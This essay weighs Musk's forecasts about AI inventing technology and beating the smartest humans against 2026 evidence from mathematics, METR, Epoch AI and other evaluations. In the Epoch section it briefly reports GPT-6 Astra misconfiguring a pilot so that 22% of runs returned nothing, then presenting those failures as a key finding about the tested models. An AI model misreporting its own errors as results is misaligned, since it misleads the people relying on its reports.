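New technology is the lowest bar of the three, since most new technology is minor. It is uncertain whether a method of calculation counts. Search engines and video compression are largely algorithms, and people call them technology, but a proof that some algorithm exists is less clearly technology. Musk's phrase from July 2025, "actually useful", is a sensible test, under which an algorithm would count once it does a job for somebody.

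The most impressive algorithm that AI had found by the due date multiplies matrices, which are grids of numbers. Computers spend much of their time on this when they train and run AI models. The schoolbook method for two grids with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications, because the answer has n² entries and each one needs n multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen split each grid into four blocks and found a way to multiply the grids using seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. Repeating this on smaller and smaller blocks lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81.

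Later mathematicians lowered the exponent to about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it added a proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. For grids with 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion. The previous record exponent gives about three billion, so even in theory the gain over earlier human work is only threefold at that size.

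There may be no gain in practice. An exponent describes how the work grows as the grids get very large, but it leaves out a constant multiplier that can be enormous. Programmers sometimes use Strassen's method, but the methods with exponents near 2.37 have multipliers so large that they would be slower than the schoolbook method on any grid a real computer could hold. We can't tell from the new exponent whether OpenAI's method has the same flaw, so the result, though great mathematics, isn't evidence of a useful technology.

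Google DeepMind has a more modest but clearly useful example. Its AlphaEvolve system has language models propose programs, scores the programs automatically and keeps improving the best ones. The paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports that the system found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. Google now uses the rule, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Engineers chose the problem and wrote the scoring test, but the AI came up with the rule. DeepMind announced this in May 2025, two months before Musk said that Grok had yet to invent anything.

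Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is one of the best-documented cases of AI contributing to a physical invention. The biotech company Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a 12-week trial with 71 patients. The amount of air that patients could forcefully breathe out rose by an average of 98 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 milliliters on a placebo. The trial was small and mainly designed to check safety, so it's too early to say that the drug works. Chemists also had to make and test the candidate molecules, and doctors ran the trial.

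Insilico had chosen this molecule by 2021, more than two years before DealBook. If an invention counts when AI supplies the central idea and people do the rest, AI was already inventing technology when Musk made his forecast. He presumably meant something more independent. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule comes closer to that, although people still told the system what to look for.

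## Whether AI now beats the smartest human at everything

The strict reading covers every task, so one real defeat refutes it, no matter how many victories AI has. It also compares AI with the best person at each task, not an average person. No human could meet that standard, since the world's best mathematician would lose to a professional illustrator at drawing. An AI therefore falls short if it only matches a competent professional at some task, and clearly so if it does worse.

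The defeat has to be real and to have lasted until 29 November 2026, and many don't last. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive puzzles, came out in March 2026. The AI has to explore each puzzle, work out the goal and learn the rules as it goes. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) described this as natural for people and still at the frontier of AI research. Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Greg Kamradt, of the foundation behind the benchmark, said on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels.

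Other apparent failures come from faults in the tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of six physics benchmarks. All six had flaws, such as wrong reference answers and grading mistakes, and substantially understated what the models could do as a result.

### Problems that had defeated everyone

The best evidence for the strict reading comes from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that, under a smooth outside force, an initially smooth flow can reach infinite speed. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

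Credit for it is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the agents were less original than they seemed, though they still finished something no person had published.

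On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blowup with no outside force, which Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026). The two relied heavily on AI, so the result is the work of Musk's "machine-augmented humans" rather than of AI alone.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was settled in November 2026, also with the help of AI. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. After these two results, nobody can reasonably claim that AI only repeats what people already know. But solving famous problems is only one part of mathematics, and people had posed both of these.

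In software, AI's lead covers many more tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, grades each task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. According to Antipov's Russian account of the study, *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* (2026), METR often couldn't find any expert who could outdo the best models.

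METR's comparisons come close to the strict standard for this kind of work but don't quite meet it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people in them are professionals METR hires in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are good, but METR did not choose them as the best in the world. For 31 of the 36 harder tasks METR added, specialists estimated how long a person would take, because a full trial with people would have cost too much.

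### Where AI still loses to ordinary professionals

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave AI models tasks from its employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Staff graded the results against the standard they expect of one another. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could hand over the task.

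*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. Fable 5.2 rose to about 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

Some of the mistakes were basic. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

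The result makes AI look slightly worse than it is. Before publishing in October, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time, and removing tasks that AI can do tends to make a test show AI failing. This selection doesn't matter for the strict reading of Musk's forecast, because a single task that AI can't do as well as a person is enough to show that it doesn't beat the smartest human at everything. Epoch's standard was also a good employee, not the best researcher or designer alive.

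The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid for and measures how often judges find the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. The top score rose sixteenfold in about a year, but the best model still did worse than the professional on nearly three in five projects.

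Those tests used public models, but an unreleased one could also fulfill the forecast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes work inside a leading laboratory, where staff can presumably use the best models available. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

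These success rates are far lower than METR's results would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time. The length extrapolated from METR's benchmark was 33 times what OpenAI saw in its own work with the same models. Naam also considers the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible, even for a person, in which case the 46% understates how well the agents did. But a great many tasks would have to be impossible to explain a success rate below half.

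AI models fail at some tasks that almost anyone can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

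Random errors could explain the drop to 86%. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will get five answers in a row right about 86% of the time. People make careless mistakes too, so the gap between them and the models is probably smaller than 14 points. The exam is therefore weaker evidence against Musk's forecast than Epoch's test or the Remote Labor Index, where the human work was plainly better.

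A low AI score is even weaker evidence when there is no human score to compare it with. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the best model scored 19.3% on 206 specialist tasks in fields from chip design to law. Safety filters sometimes stopped models from attempting the tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and no single person could do well in all of these fields.

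### How one system can do both

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call AI models' abilities "jagged" because a model can be an expert at many hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. Much of this unevenness comes from training. A computer can run a program or check a proof within minutes, so developers can have a model practice on an enormous number of coding and math problems and reward it whenever it succeeds. But testing whether a research idea is promising may take months of experiments, and the answer may not reduce to a score.

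Automatic checking also helps when the model is in use. Suppose each attempt at a proof has one chance in a thousand of succeeding. If the attempts are independent, 10,000 of them will almost certainly include at least one success, and the proof checker will identify it. Suppose the same model then does a job with 50 steps, gets each step right 98% of the time, and has nobody checking its work. It will finish without a mistake only 36% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a system could solve a problem that no mathematician had solved and still fail at an afternoon's office work.

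AI so far isn't a reliable judge, which limits the obvious remedy of having AI check AI. Antipov reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored some evaluation tasks designed by GPT-6 Astra an average of 0.2 points higher than a human expert did, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Epoch's November test, models preferred their own output to better human work.

METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models tended to propose familiar kinds of test that a computer can mark, even when METR told them not to. The best models graded critiques of philosophical arguments better than METR would expect of experts given five minutes, but no public model matched experts given 15 minutes.

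This weakness is shrinking. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. But the philosophy result, which dates from the month the forecast came due, is a clear counterexample, and the people who beat the AI needed only 15 minutes.

### Teams of agents and physical work

If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, they put in a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century of nonstop work by one agent. It seems unfair to compare that with the work of one mathematician.

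On the other hand, the agents may all be copies of the same program. One advantage a machine has over a person is that it can copy itself, and Musk said nothing that rules this out.

Read strictly, the forecast is wrong whether or not teams of AI copies count. Excluding teams rules out the Navier–Stokes proof, the most impressive evidence for the forecast. Even if teams count, AI still falls short on work that can't be checked automatically. For example, when Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic in its house style, the model included so much information that the chart was hard to read. Thousands of copies would produce thousands of charts, and the models would be poor judges of which one to keep.

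It is harder to tell whether the forecast covers physical work. In August 2026 Musk limited his newest forecast to "anything digital", but at DealBook he said "at anything". Taken literally, that includes surgery, plumbing and football, and no robot in 2026 could match the best people at those. But "smarter" normally refers to thinking, and a person can be the smartest in the world without being good at physical work, so it is more natural to read him as leaving it out. The forecast still fails on the strict reading, because every task in the tests by Epoch, METR and OpenAI was digital.

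### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

Some people in the industry say that AGI is already here. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, when an AI would be able to start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied. He pointed out that Fridman had said a billion and had not said the company must stay that valuable. Kahn notes that few AI researchers would accept Fridman's definition of AGI. It also differs from the one Huang gave at DealBook.

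Later in the same podcast, Huang said the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia were "zero percent". He evidently thinks AGI has arrived and that a very large team of agents still can't do what he and his colleagues did. These opinions are compatible only because his version of AGI requires much less than the strict reading does.

Similar claims followed as the models improved. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AGI was here, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

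Even the more demanding definitions of AGI that Kahn collects require much less than beating the best human at everything. Researchers at Google DeepMind propose that an AGI should at least match the median adult in ten areas, including memory, attention and social understanding. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety compared AI with a well-educated adult and gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 57%. OpenAI's charter requires AI to outperform people at "most economically valuable work". An AI could meet all three definitions and still lose to the best specialists in hundreds of fields, so even if Huang and Brockman were right, that would not make Musk right on the strict reading.

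Gary Marcus, the critic who has tried to get Musk to bet, has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. In December 2024 they agreed on ten challenges, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. On 2 September 2026 Marcus put the number AI had met so far at about zero.

That count soon looked too low. One challenge is to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. That autumn, AI produced very long computer-checked proofs, including the one on Yang–Mills theory. Such a proof needs a checkable version of every older theorem it uses, so AI has probably met this challenge or come very close.

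Whether AI has met two more of the challenges is debatable. One is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it could, though those puzzles are much simpler than a commercial game. The other is to make a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery with little or no human involvement. The Navier–Stokes proof, published six days after Marcus's count, is the best candidate, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and a judge would first have to decide how much the agents relied on Buckmaster.

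A fair count in early December 2026 would therefore be between one and three. The other seven include writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, legal briefs with no invented cases, and a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. They also include two tasks that ordinary people do, following the plot of a new film and understanding a new novel. For most of the seven, nobody has published a test that would settle whether AI can do them, so it may already be able to do some.
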